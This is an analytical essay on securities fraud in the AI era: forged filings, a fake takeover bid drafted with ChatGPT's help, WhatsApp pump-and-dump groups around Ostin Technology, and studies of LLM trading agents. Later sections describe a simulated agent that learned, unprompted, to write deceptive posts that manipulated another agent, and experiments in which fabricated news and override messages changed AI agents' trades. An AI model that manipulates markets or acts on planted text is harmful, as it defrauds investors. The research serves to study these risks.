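Between late August and late October 2026, the SEC brought a series of cases accusing defendants of filing false government paperwork to make bogus investment businesses look genuine. None of the cases was a pump-and-dump, because the defendants were not trying to move the price of a listed stock.

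The largest group was 38 entities that, according to the SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026), posed as legitimate advisory firms on the form that investment advisers file. The SEC alleges that they gave Colorado addresses where they had no presence and named auditors that appear in no public registry. Many reported identical or nearly identical figures.

A month later the SEC sued two entities behind Cryptoaiml, a supposed AI trading platform for cryptocurrency, alleging that they took about $12.5 million from more than 300 people. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes a notice filed with the SEC that had a forged notarization and named an executive who does not seem to exist. The platform's website allegedly displayed the notice as proof that the SEC had certified the business, although filing such a notice does not certify a business.

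On October 29 the SEC charged BG Wealth Sharing and DSJ Exchange over an alleged $130 million fraud, as Newsfile (2026) reported. The Washington State Department of Financial Institutions had already found that BG Wealth made a false adviser filing with the SEC, that DSJ made a false registration with the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, and that both then produced fake certificates. Like the sham takeover bids, all three cases exploit the mistaken belief that an official has checked any document that appears in an official database.

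### What a generative model changes

The closest recent case to an AI-written forgery involved Touchstone Exploration, a small oil and gas company traded in Toronto and on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. Christopher Woolcott, a shareholder, admitted inventing a takeover approach with false identities and forged documents, according to *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences* by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets. Tech Times UK's *Man Used ChatGPT to Fake £154 Million Oil Company Takeover* (2026) reports from court that he had used ChatGPT for document templates and guidance. He had bought almost £70,000 of Touchstone shares and hoped they would double in value.

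The plan failed. Touchstone's chief executive thought a cash offer at nearly twice the share price was too good to be true. Woolcott met him in a London hotel under a false name and pressed for the board to announce the bid. There is no report that the board did so, or that the share price moved. Woolcott received a two-year suspended sentence in November 2026, according to the FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026).

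ChatGPT could help Woolcott write a takeover offer, but he still needed a way to publish it that investors would trust. Companies on AIM announce takeover approaches through an approved regulatory news service, so he needed Touchstone to announce his. He had also joined a Discord group for Touchstone investors, where he intended to leak the supposed deal. He needed no one's approval to post there, but investors would presumably have trusted a rumour from an unknown member less than a company announcement. It is unclear how much ChatGPT contributed to the documents, since he took logos from Google and improvised the signatures himself.

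No case from 2025 or 2026 appears to document an AI-written press release, filing or news report that moved the price of a small stock. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because readers cannot tell from fluent text whether a person or AI wrote it, AI-detection software makes mistakes, and prosecutors can prove a fraud without establishing how the defendant drafted the release. The law firm McDermott warns in *Short of Human* that "recent incidents" have shown how AI can create convincing false attacks on a company's stock, but it does not name any of them.

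The quality of the prose does not seem to have limited the earlier forgers much. A model would have spelled Fitbit's name correctly, but the stock rose by more than 10% despite the error. Jakob's release deceived a newswire and at least one news service in 2000. A more polished text would also not have delayed the company's denial.

Generative models probably make more difference to the material around an announcement than to the announcement itself. An investor who looked up Fitbit's supposed bidder in 2016 would have found almost nothing. A forger can now cheaply produce a website for a bidder or customer, with staff biographies and articles that appear to confirm the deal. *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots* (Dupré, 2026) reports that an agency called Movchan used fictitious publicists, some with AI-generated faces, to pitch stories to journalists. That case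 involved promotion rather than stock fraud, but a reporter looking for a second source could be deceived in the same way.

Models can also write in many languages. For a small US-listed company that operates abroad, a forger could support a false English press release with fake local news reports that most American investors cannot judge. Nobody seems to have measured whether such reports make investors more likely to buy, or whether they delay a correction. Any effect should be largest in microcaps, because investors have the least other information to check the reports against.

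### Checks at the source

Newswires can make it harder to open or take over a client account. GlobeNewswire said it had added authentication steps after the fake Walmart release, according to Fox Business' *GlobeNewswire blames Walmart-Litecoin fakery on 'fraudulent user account'*. A wire can also phone the company at a number already on file, which would probably have exposed both the Emulex and the Walmart releases. These checks won't stop a forger who can use a less careful wire that traders and websites also accept, and a forger may know a wire's routines from having worked there, as Jakob did.

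The SEC has tightened access to EDGAR since 2016, when Murray's sham company applied with a falsified notary stamp and received its login codes the same day. Since September 2025, people who file on EDGAR have had to log in with personal credentials and a second proof of identity, and each filing entity has had to name the administrators who control its account. These rules make it harder to use a stolen password and easier to trace a filing to a person. But the SEC does not confirm that a bidder has the money or intends to buy before it makes a takeover notice public. The 2026 adviser cases are not evidence of how well the new login works, because advisers submit their forms through a different system.

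In Hong Kong and Australia, listed companies submit announcements to the exchange, which publishes them on its website, so investors have one official place to check. An Australian company must wait for the exchange to confirm publication before it releases market-sensitive news anywhere else. If a supposed announcement is missing from the official site, a journalist or data service has good reason not to publish it. But many investors never check the site. A rumour in a chat group can move a thinly traded stock even if it isn't presented as an official announcement, and a false story about a customer or a bidder need not appear to come from the listed company.

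American exchanges rely more on advance notice. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange require listed companies to tell them about material news at least ten minutes before publishing it during trading hours, which gives the exchange time to decide whether to halt the stock. The rule also helps detect forgeries, since a dramatic release is suspicious if the company gave the exchange no notice. But missing notice is a weak signal, because honest companies sometimes forget to give it and outside bidders don't have to. The rules don't cover over-the-counter companies, which have no listing exchange to notify.

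A digital signature could show where an announcement came from even after other websites had copied it. The company would use a secret key to compute a code from the exact text of the release. Anyone with the matching public key could check the code, and changing a single character would make the check fail. Readers would still need a reliable source for each company's public key, perhaps the exchange. A thief who obtained the secret key could sign anything. Signatures would also help little until most companies used them, because unsigned releases would still be normal. The company's signature would not cover a headline or summary of the release, because that is new text.

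A company that lies about a contract can pass all of these checks. It has a real account at the newswire and valid credentials for EDGAR. It can also notify the exchange ten minutes early and put a genuine signature on the false release.

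## Generated posts, impersonated experts and private chat groups

Stricter checks on official announcements do little against organizers who find buyers on social media. These organizers advertise under someone else's name, move people who respond into private chat groups, and tell them which stock to buy. Regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States described this method in very similar terms in 2026. US prosecutors have brought charges over one large such scheme involving shares of Ostin Technology, though sources on the case disagree about whether AI was used.

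### From an advertisement to a private group

ASIC, Australia's securities regulator, described the usual sequence in a 2026 warning issued after a spike in reports. A person sees an investment post that uses the image of a well-known commentator or financial institution. Clicking it leads to a group on WhatsApp or another messaging service, where someone posing as the expert, or as the expert's assistant, recommends shares, mostly on foreign exchanges. Other members, who often work for the organizers, describe their profits from earlier tips. The newcomers buy, the price rises, and the organizers sell. One share in ASIC's warning climbed to almost US$11 and soon fell to US$1.

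The Yonkers Times' *Attorney General James Warns New Yorkers of Investment Scams on Meta Platforms* carries an April 2026 alert from New York's attorney general, Letitia James, that describes the same route. The advertisements on Facebook and Instagram have used the fund manager Cathie Wood, the CNBC presenter Joe Kernen and the television investor Kevin O'Leary without permission. Others feature little-known financial advisers whom a particular cultural or local community trusts. The first tips in the group sometimes make money, which encourages members to invest much more in a later one.

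Looking up an adviser's name in an official register, as regulators recommend, can fail to reveal an impersonator because the name belongs to a real, licensed professional. The lookup exposes the fraud only if the person then contacts the adviser using the details in the register, not those given in the chat.

According to James, moving the conversation to an encrypted service hides it from the social media platform's moderators. It also hides it from researchers and exchanges. Renault could collect millions of tweets about small stocks because they were public, but an outsider cannot search WhatsApp groups in the same way. The advertisement may be the only part of the campaign that outsiders can see.

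The *Investor Alert* (2026) from the Canadian Securities Administrators, the council of Canada's provincial and territorial regulators, has the most detail on the instructions to buy. Organizers tell each member to buy a specific quantity at a specific price on a specific date, then ask for confirmation. They may claim to have inside information or mention a coming takeover. Some groups exist to promote a single stock. The organizers prefer small companies with a limited public float, often based abroad. Some organizers build a friendship or romance with a victim before mentioning investments.

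Members place these orders through their own brokers and receive real shares. ASIC thinks this makes the fraud more convincing, since victims can see the shares in a genuine account. Fraudsters also use similar chat groups for a different scheme, in which the trading itself is fake. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports on SEC allegations that hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million in cash and cryptocurrency to supposed AI stock trading. An exchange has no record of these fake trades, whereas every victim's purchase in a pump-and-dump passes through the market. The messages that prompt those purchases are sent outside it.

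### What a generative model can supply

A language model could write many of the messages in a pump-and-dump scheme, but the fraudsters would still have to supply the shares and the accounts needed to sell them.

| Stage | What a generative model can supply | What the organizers still need |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement or post | Video, voice or pictures of a known person, with text in many languages | Money for advertising, and a platform that accepts it |
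| Private group | Quick, fluent replies to each newcomer in the supposed expert's manner | Accounts that the messaging service does not close |
| Staged agreement | Many members who write differently, and invented testimonials | Someone to choose the stock and coordinate the story |
| Instructions to buy | Research reports and answers to doubts | Victims with savings, and a stock that their orders can move |
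| Sale of the organizers' shares | Little beyond help with paperwork | Cheap shares, people to hold accounts, and brokers who will accept the shares |

A model may save fraudsters the most work in staging agreement among group members. A person pretending to be thirty investors has to remember what each one has said and avoid giving them all the same habits of speech. Copied wording made the fake Twitter accounts in Renault's study fairly easy to recognize, but a model can word every message differently. Neither the Ostin court papers nor the 2026 warnings attribute the staged members to AI, however, so this is an inference from what models can do.

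Cyabra, a company that sells tools for finding fake accounts, estimates that they made up 17% of stock market conversations in 2025, up from 13% in 2024. It does not explain how it identified them, and the estimate doesn't measure how many posts were AI-generated, since a person can write every post on a fake account. Cyabra's examples, Berkshire Hathaway and Tesla, are among the largest companies in the world, so the estimate is a poor guide to thinly traded stocks.

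### The Ostin Technology case

The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Yan Zhao and Lai Kui Sen* (2025), an indictment filed in a federal court in Virginia in September 2025, gives the most detailed public account of a chat-group scheme. Sen was one of two chief executives of Ostin, a Nasdaq-listed Cayman Islands company with its main offices in Nanjing, which described itself as a maker of display modules for consumer electronics and cars. Zhao presented himself as a financial adviser. Both men are presumed innocent.

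On April 14, 2025, Ostin's shares closed at $0.80, near their lowest price in a year. Ostin then sold about 9.1 million new shares for $5 million to fifteen investors, whom prosecutors describe as conspirators. The deal also included warrants, which gave the investors the right to buy up to 90.9 million more shares at a set price. By May 2 the share price had reached $3.12. The investors could have made a large profit by using the warrants, but none did. On May 3, Ostin exchanged the warrants for another 70.9 million shares at no charge.

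The fifteen investors now held about 80 million shares, roughly 75% of the company's Class A ordinary shares, and were free to sell them immediately. They had paid an average of $0.0625 per share. Ostin disclosed both transactions in filings with the SEC. Prosecutors call the filings misleading because they left out the alleged plan to promote the stock and sell as the price rose.

According to the indictment, the promotion began by April 15, the day Ostin announced the first deal. Promoters recruited people on social media and brought them into WhatsApp groups, where they impersonated real investment advisers. They promised guaranteed returns, such as 80% to 150% within weeks. They also pressed members to post screenshots showing they had bought the stock, and removed people who refused or raised concerns. A new member would therefore have seen a group in which everyone seemed to have bought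 the stock and to have no doubts about it.

Issuing this many new shares would normally lower a stock's price, because each share represents a smaller part of the company. Ostin's price instead rose to $9.40 on June 26, nearly twelve times the April 14 close. Its market value had grown from about $22 million in April to more than $1 billion, although the company had announced no news that would explain the rise. By the close that day, the price had fallen 94% to $0.55.

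The indictment itemizes sales from four of the investors' accounts. The averages below are calculated from its totals for sales before the crash.

| Account holder | Shares sold | Proceeds | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspirator 1 | 2,390,770 | $11.6 million | $4.86 |
| Conspirator 2 | 436,364 | $1.8 million | $4.06 |
| Conspirator 3 | 4,763,161 | $27.4 million | $5.74 |
| Conspirator 4 | 363,636 | $1.5 million | $4.15 |
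| All four | 7,953,931 | $42.2 million | $5.31 |

All four began selling on May 12, more than six weeks before the peak, and made most of their sales while the price was still climbing. But Conspirator 3 still had almost 2.8 million shares two days before the crash, and Conspirator 1 sold 809,227 shares after it for about 46 cents each. The itemized sales do not show who was selling when the price collapsed.

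Prosecutors say the whole group took in more than $110 million from selling shares. If the other investors also sold at about $5.31, the group sold about 21 million shares, or roughly a quarter of its holding. All 80 million shares were worth about $750 million at the peak price, so the group collected around 15% of that. Selling more would have lowered the price, but all the shares together had cost only $5 million, so the group still took in about 22 times their cost.

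The group's control of most of the shares also fits a ramp-and-dump, although prosecutors do not allege that its members pushed up the price with their own purchases.

The alleged sales required the cooperation of brokers, and much of the indictment concerns how Zhao and Sen dealt with them. One broker wanted confirmation from Ostin that two of the investors had acquired their shares properly. Sen emailed it on April 25, and the broker's firm opened the first account that day. Sen later assured the broker that neither investor was affiliated with the company. A language model would have corrected the English in these emails, one of which ended, "Any question please let me know without any hesitate", but the firm opened the accounts despite the mistakes.

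Most of the proceeds went into funds holding US Treasury securities, which the account holders then transferred to a brokerage firm in Hong Kong. All four had supplied statements from accounts there that showed almost the same balances. The Justice Department's *Co-CEO of Chinese Publicly Traded Technology Company and Financial Advisor Indicted* reports that US authorities seized nearly $10 million and credits FINRA's market abuse group with referring the matter.

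The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Yan Zhao and Lai Kui Sen*, lists the prosecution as pending before Judge Michael Nachmanoff. The department last updated the page on September 15, 2025, so it would not show a later plea or trial. Nasdaq halted trading in Ostin on September 12, 2025, and the halt was still in force when investors sued the company in February 2026.

In June 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan sought the forfeiture of proceeds from two more alleged pump-and-dumps, in the Nasdaq-listed Hong Kong companies CTRL Group and Dreamland, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Attorney Announces Recovery Of $19.5 Million* (2026).

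### How far AI enters the record

Neither the 24-page indictment nor the Justice Department's announcement of the charges mentions AI or deepfakes, which are synthetic videos, images or recordings of real people. Prosecutors allege impersonation, which can be done with only a name and a photograph.

The claim about AI comes from the investors' lawsuit, *Gordon v. Ostin Technology Group Co., Ltd* (2026). Seven plaintiffs filed it in February 2026 after their lawyers had gathered information from more than 235 victims. The plaintiffs allege that people who clicked on Facebook or Instagram advertisements saw AI-generated videos of prominent figures, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu, the actress Gal Gadot and the Goldman Sachs strategist David Kostin.

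The plaintiffs also describe the groups in more detail than the prosecutors do. Promoters allegedly used the names, photographs and credentials of real advisers but supplied different contact details. One group bore the name of Karen Finerman, a CNBC personality. Some groups had hundreds of members, who received daily instructions to buy within a stated price range and hold. Promoters first recommended legitimate stocks that produced small profits. Later, they claimed that a large display company was about to buy Ostin, and backed the story with a 20-page market report. The plaintiffs attribute only the videos to AI, although a model could write such a report in minutes.

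Their complaint contains errors on other points. It says the share price rose 1,175%, but the prices it gives, $0.78 and $9.40, imply a rise of about 1,105%. It also says the promotion began on May 11 and wrongly claims that the indictment confirms this date. A promotion that began then could not explain why the price had almost quadrupled by May 2. These errors do not show that the plaintiffs are wrong about the videos, which many of the victims could have seen for themselves. But recognizing that a video is fake is easier than establishing how someone made it, and the plaintiffs still have to prove their case.

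Caixin's *A U.S.-Listed Chinese Microcap Sat at the Center of a $110 Million* (2026) opens by describing a scheme driven by AI-generated deepfakes that cost investors more than $110 million, "according to U.S. prosecutors". Neither the indictment nor the announcement supports the natural reading that prosecutors were the source for the deepfake claim. Caixin may have meant to attribute only the loss to them. It also says the videos and advertisements impersonated Musk, O'Leary, the investor Bill Ackman and the market commentator Tom Lee. Of these four, only Musk is on the plaintiffs' list of people in the videos, so Caixin probably had another source as well.

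Prosecutors do mention AI in other fraud cases. In November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three foreign nationals (Justice Department, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence*, 2026). The defendants allegedly used AI to pose as company executives and lawyers, and took in more than $129 million (Li, *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme*, 2026). They are accused of defrauding companies, not of manipulating a stock.

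This comparison only weakly supports the view that the Ostin prosecutors had no strong evidence of AI use when they brought the charges, because a different office brought the other case more than a year later. Prosecutors who had seen a deepfake could also reasonably have left it out, since they did not need it to prove the fraud.

Regulators say more definitely that scammers use AI, but they do not measure how often. ASIC cites AI-generated deepfake videos of well-known personalities as a sign that scams are becoming harder to spot. It reports that Australians lost A$837.7 million to investment scams in 2025, but not how much of that involved pump-and-dumps or deepfakes. The Canadian alert describes the whole scheme, including the impersonation of celebrities and politicians, but does not mention AI.

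James warns of deepfakes at length, but her example of an advertisement for a possible pump-and-dump simply uses a photograph of O'Leary without his permission. Her alert was part of a joint effort by several states to make Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, review advertisements more thoroughly. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Warns Pennsylvanians to Beware of Investment Scams* (2026) and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns Californians of Investment Scams* (2026) describe the use of deepfakes in almost the same words as hers, so the three alerts are best treated as one warning rather than three independent observations.

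### Experiments on AI persuasion

To replace the people who run a chat group, a model has to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested the persuasiveness of AI systems in other settings. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, they report that the systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

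*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

The open conversation more closely resembles a fraudulent chat group, where the supposed expert hides their identity and motive but openly urges members to buy a named stock. The small effect of the hidden arguments is therefore not very reassuring. It may be more relevant to a different tactic, in which someone occasionally praises a company in conversations about other things.

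Neither experiment tested whether people would buy a stock. The donation result is more relevant than the result on policy opinions because it involved real money. But donors do not expect their money back, whereas investors have to believe that the price will rise and may put in much of their life savings. Greed and the fear of missing out might make it easier to persuade people to buy a stock than to donate, but the size of the sum might make them more careful.

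The experiments also leave out most of what makes these groups unusual. Victims in the Ostin groups allegedly heard from someone they believed was a licensed adviser, surrounded by members who claimed to have bought already, after earlier tips had made money. If victims are persuaded mainly by that setting, a more eloquent model would add little. Researchers could test this directly in a simulated market by putting volunteers in chat groups about invented stocks, with some groups run by people and others by models. Comparing groups with and without staged members would show how much the apparent agreement influences them.

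### How much cheaper AI makes the fraud

Chat groups take far more labour than the spam that Frieder and Zittrain studied, because someone has to answer questions and keep up a friendly relationship for weeks. Language models are good at answering messages, which is one reason to think AI will make this fraud much cheaper.

The saving matters more when each victim spends less. Suppose that one worker earning $1,000 a month can keep up conversations with 100 recruits, and that one recruit in ten buys the stock after two and a half months. The wages come to $250 for each buyer. If a buyer spends $50,000, wages are 0.5% of that, and a free model would barely change the organizers' profit. If a buyer spends $500, wages are half of that, and a free model would make someone who was a poor target worth pursuing.

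These numbers are invented, but the Ostin plaintiffs report individual losses of between $7,000 and more than $1 million, which are much nearer to the first case. One of the seven, a retired entrepreneur in Wisconsin, allegedly lost more than $240,000 of his own money and nearly $476,000 in purchases for his wife. If victims spent $50,000 each on average, 2,200 people could have supplied all of the group's $110 million. With that much money from each victim, organizers could afford to pay people to write every message.

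Such schemes also worked before generative models were widely available. Hong Kong's SFC described ramp-and-dumps with social media accomplices in 2020. In Australia, four people who used Telegram chats to pump up local stocks received prison terms in December 2025 after pleading guilty. ASIC did not mention AI in its account of that case.

AI could still change who becomes a target. The Ostin plaintiffs live in Israel, Canada, the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The alleged videos of Netanyahu and Gadot would make most sense as bait for Israelis. Fraudsters used to need people who knew a country's language and celebrities to prepare a separate campaign for it, but models now let them do this cheaply. Models also make it less useful to look for spelling mistakes, as James's alert advises investors to do. If the wage calculation is roughly right, the clearest sign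 of cheaper recruitment would be a growing number of victims who lost a few hundred dollars each.

A rise in complaints, like the one the FBI reported in 2025, is consistent with both views. Generative models were improving quickly at the time, but a larger supply of suitable small stocks would also lead to more complaints, even if the organizers used no AI.

The supply of stocks and brokerage accounts also limits how many schemes organizers can run, even when messages are cheaper to produce. Each scheme needs a company whose shares the organizers can get at very low prices, and brokers who will let them sell. According to the Ostin indictment, Zhao had already directed clients' sales in two other Chinese companies through some of the same brokers, around the time those stocks crashed. On the day Ostin collapsed, he allegedly joined two of these brokers in a chat named after the ticker symbol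 of another company, whose shares fell by about 95% a month later. If prosecutors are right, the same few brokers handled sales in four stocks, which suggests that access to brokerage accounts was harder to replace than the people writing the messages.

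## Trading programs that read and write posts

Some trading programs read news and posts and place orders based on them. A false message can trigger those orders before any person has believed it, whereas the chat groups in the Ostin case depended on persuading people one at a time.

### From text to order

Some trading programs collect headlines or posts that mention a stock, score their tone, and buy or sell when the score is clearly positive or negative. FINRA's *Social Media-Influenced Investing* (2025) describes brokers, exchanges and hedge funds that treat social media as useful data, and software that gathers posts and measures their sentiment.

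The scoring can be very simple. In a simulation by David Byrd, a computer scientist at Bowdoin College, a language model labels each post positive, neutral or negative and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. The trading program then adds up the confidence for each label, as Byrd (2025) explains in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*:

h(l) = Σ c_p, summed over every post p with label l

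The program trades on the label with the highest total confidence. Suppose it reads two negative posts with confidences of 0.7 and 0.6, a positive one at 0.9 and a neutral one at 0.8. The negative total is 1.3, so it sells. One more positive post at 0.9 would raise the positive total to 1.8, and the program would buy. The totals don't account for who wrote a post or whether it is true.

More elaborate systems often have the same gap. Most that use language models to score sentiment do not control for source quality, according to *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026). Some do limit repetition. For example, *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) merges coverage of the same story before scoring it, so a hundred copies count no more than one. That should reduce the effect of a burst of copied posts, but a single forged press release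 would still be scored.

Commercial services can score a news article within milliseconds, as von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015) note in *First to 'read' the news*. A person needs a few seconds to read the headline. By then a program may have bought the stock, and if the stock is thinly traded, the order may have raised its price. People who arrive later see a dramatic headline and a rising price, and may take the rise as confirmation of the news.

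In *First to "Read" the News* (2018), the same three economists separated the effect of the score from that of the news. A provider of news scores had released a new version of its software, which let them identify articles that the old version had misjudged, for example by rating a trivial story as highly relevant. They report that the scores affected prices regardless of what the article contained. The errors caused only small distortions, which the market soon corrected. The scores had the most influence on the response to press releases.

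Those mistakes were about genuine articles, so anyone could correct them by reading the text. A mistake caused by a forged release is harder to correct because the text itself is false, even if the program scores its tone perfectly. Trading on headlines is also more tempting with small companies' stocks. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* summarizes work by Lopez-Lira and Tang, who found that a language model's headline scores predicted later returns especially well for smaller stocks.

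### Byrd's simulation

Byrd mainly wanted to know whether a program that could post as well as trade would learn to influence other traders. His simulated exchange replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders for nine heavily traded symbols. Two agents (programs that choose their own actions) traded alongside them. To keep the posts away from real investors, Byrd built an offline social media feed. He used small language models from Meta to fill it with more than 500,000 posts about the historical orders.

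About once a minute, the reading agent took a random sample of recent posts, scored them with the rule above and traded in the direction of their prevailing tone.

The posting agent used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, at first randomly, and gradually favours those that bring more reward. Its reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value since its last action. Roughly every 30 seconds, the agent received data on its holdings and recent snapshots of the order book, then produced two numbers. One set how many shares to buy or sell. The other, between -1 and 1, set the tone of a post, which a language model then wrote. The agent had no information about what either number meant.

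Byrd ran 180 trials in which both agents traded but the posting agent's messages were switched off, and another 180 in which its messages entered the feed, with 20 trials per symbol in each condition. The posting agent's average daily profits were as follows.

| Symbol | Posts off | Posts on |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | $570 | $893 |
| AMD | $437 | $1,200 |
| Amazon | $773 | $1,086 |
| Google | $742 | $299 |
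| Intel | $95 | $117 |
| Nvidia | $751 | $1,273 |
| Palantir | $33 | -$15 |
| SPY (a fund that tracks the S&P 500) | $568 | $1,032 |
| Tesla | $826 | $1,344 |
| Average | $533 | $803 |

The posting agent's average profit rose by about 50%, and it rose in seven of the nine symbols. The reading agent's average loss grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the posting agent learned to choose a tone that made the reading agent trade in its favour.

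If that is right, the agent learned to manipulate the market without being told to. Byrd rewarded it only for profit. The language model that wrote the posts had no stake in the trades and only wrote in the tone requested. The agent could request whichever tone earned the most, whether or not it reflected an honest view of the stock. When a person praises a stock for that reason, regulators call it manipulation. Byrd did, however, build the connection between the posts and the reading agent's trades, so the agent only had to discover how to use it. He titled a later conference paper *The Accidental Pump and Dump* (2025).

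The 50% figure may not hold for other trading periods, because Byrd measured these profits on the same replayed hour of data that the agent had trained on. In an earlier test without the reading agent, average profit was more than $500 on the training hour but only about $20 on a half-hour from later the same day.

The results also varied widely between trials. For seven of the nine symbols, the standard deviation of daily profit was between about $1,300 and $2,700, while the average improvement was $270. If all the trials were independent, the standard error of that improvement would be nearly $200, too large to rule out chance. The comparison may be more precise than this suggests because both conditions used the same five days. But even if posting had no effect, at least seven of the nine symbols would improve about 9% of the time.

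The source of the posting agent's extra $270 is also unclear. The reading agent's losses grew by less than $3 a day, so nearly all of the gain came from the replayed orders or from luck. The people who originally sent those orders could not respond to the altered prices, but in a real market they would.

The reading agent was also an easy target because it followed a fixed rule and kept trading on posts however much it lost. Real traders adjust. *First to Read the News*, an earlier version of the study by von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, documents that traders learn over time how precise the news scores are. But Byrd used some of the most liquid stocks in the world. In a microcap, the same reading agent would have moved the price much further, though the posting agent would also have found it harder to sell.

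Other studies make the general result more believable. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) reports that an agent rewarded for profit can learn to manipulate the price through its trades alone, in a market model where trades have lasting effects on the price. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), the finance professor Itay Goldstein describes simulations with several learning algorithms that did not communicate. When the value of an asset rose, the algorithms pushed its price higher still, then wound down their positions at the expense of traders who follow trends. Neither study involved posts, so Byrd's is more direct evidence that an agent can learn to use messages for profit.

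Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar warning in February 2025. He raised the possibility that AI agents told to maximize profits could converge on "coordinated market manipulation" (quoted in ALM, 2025).

### False news and AI trading agents

In newer programs, a language model reads news, prices and the account's holdings, then decides by itself whether to buy, sell or hold. Ordinary investors can now use these programs. Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading by AI agents by September 2026 (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*).

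The largest test of how such agents respond to false news is Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026). They built a simple agent on GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model, and recorded its decisions on 15 US stocks. When they added one fabricated item to the news it read, its decision changed in 62% of the main test's 3,750 runs. Messages that tried to override the agent's instructions, the usual concern in AI security, changed only 14% of decisions. When they repeated the test without an added item, none of 150 decisions changed.

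False good news, the kind used in a pump, worked better than false bad news, probably because the agent usually held no shares. It could buy on good news but often had nothing to do when the news was bad. A false item led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000. In the thin order book described earlier, an order of that size would have raised the price from $1.00 to $1.25.

The 15 stocks were mostly large companies such as Apple and Microsoft, so the test provides little direct evidence about microcaps. An agent might be harder to mislead about Apple than about a microcap, because other news would contradict the false item, or easier, because dramatic news about Apple is usually true. Nobody seems to have counted how many agents trade microcaps.

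More capable models did not reliably solve the problem. Wang and Saxena report that GPT-4o completely resisted some kinds of false content, but invented facts still changed 93% of its decisions, and GPT-5 did no better. Both models are now old, but newer ones may have the same weakness, because a true report of a sudden event and a false one can contain the same words. To tell them apart, the agent needs to know where the report came from or whether anyone else has confirmed it.

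The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes other experiments that found smaller effects. In one, 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade. In another, altering the headlines on a single day lowered a trading system's annual return by 3.67 percentage points on average. The studies used different agents, assets and measures of success, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

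### Many agents reading the same message

One mistaken agent matters less in a large market than hundreds making the same mistake at once. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, set out the reason in a formula. Take the part of each agent's trade that the gap between price and true value does not explain, and call its variance σ². If N agents trade and the average correlation between these unexplained parts is ρ, the variance of their average is

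(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding more agents cancels out their independent errors but does not reduce the errors they share. When Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated errors. They estimated that averaging over any number of models would remove only about half of a single model's variance.

Language models then traded a single asset in a simulated market. With ordinary, mixed commentary, they kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did. In another condition, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the asset was worth 25–30% less than its stated value. When all the traders were language models, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. This was a harsh test, since the comments also told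 the agents to trade on the lower value and no one contradicted the comments.

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena measured how three 2026 models responded to a single false headline, then simulated a market with many agents that behaved the same way. The headline caused a crash of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents following the DeepSeek model, in 92% of runs with 200, and in every run with 300. The 200 agents held half as many shares as a large seller whose ten-minute sale lowered the price by only 2.6%, but they caused a larger drop because they all sold within about four minutes.

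When agents traded on different schedules, 400 of them caused a crash in only 13% of runs, so the result depends heavily on timing. It also depends on the market's depth. Selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes moved the simulated price by 2.6%, so the simulated market was far more liquid than the over-the-counter stocks in the spam studies. Pumping one of those stocks would take many fewer agents.

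The headline had no effect in the simulation when agents needed a second source before acting on it. But all three models also sold after reading the fake Emulex release from 2000, which came through a real newswire, so an agent that checked only the name of the source would probably have accepted it.

### Chatbots that investors ask for advice

An investor who sees a suspicious tip may ask a chatbot about it. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three studies of whether conversations with language models correct financial misconceptions. Models designed to correct a misconception produced lasting corrections, but those told only to discuss it did no better than having people reflect alone, and undirected conversations could entrench the false belief.

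The misconceptions were general ones about investing, so it is uncertain whether a chatbot would talk someone out of buying a promoted stock. A victim convinced by weeks in a chat group may well ask leading questions, and undirected chatbots seem least helpful with those. A chatbot that searches the web may also find the false announcement and little else about the company. *Fake News, Real Crashes* cites an experiment in which adding machine-written articles to a news collection changed the predictions of models that searched it. A useful next study would have people ask chatbots about invented companies, with and without false articles in the search results, and record whether they decide to buy.

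### When nobody intended the deception

US law is hard to apply to an agent like Byrd's because its main ban on manipulative trading depends on purpose. Many fraud claims also require scienter, a guilty state of mind such as intent to deceive, which LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) says is harder to analyse when no individual formed the intent. In Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm, argues that manipulation law has always assumed an actor who means to mislead the market. The difficulty is greatest in criminal cases, and Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* suggests that prosecutors may turn to civil statutes instead.

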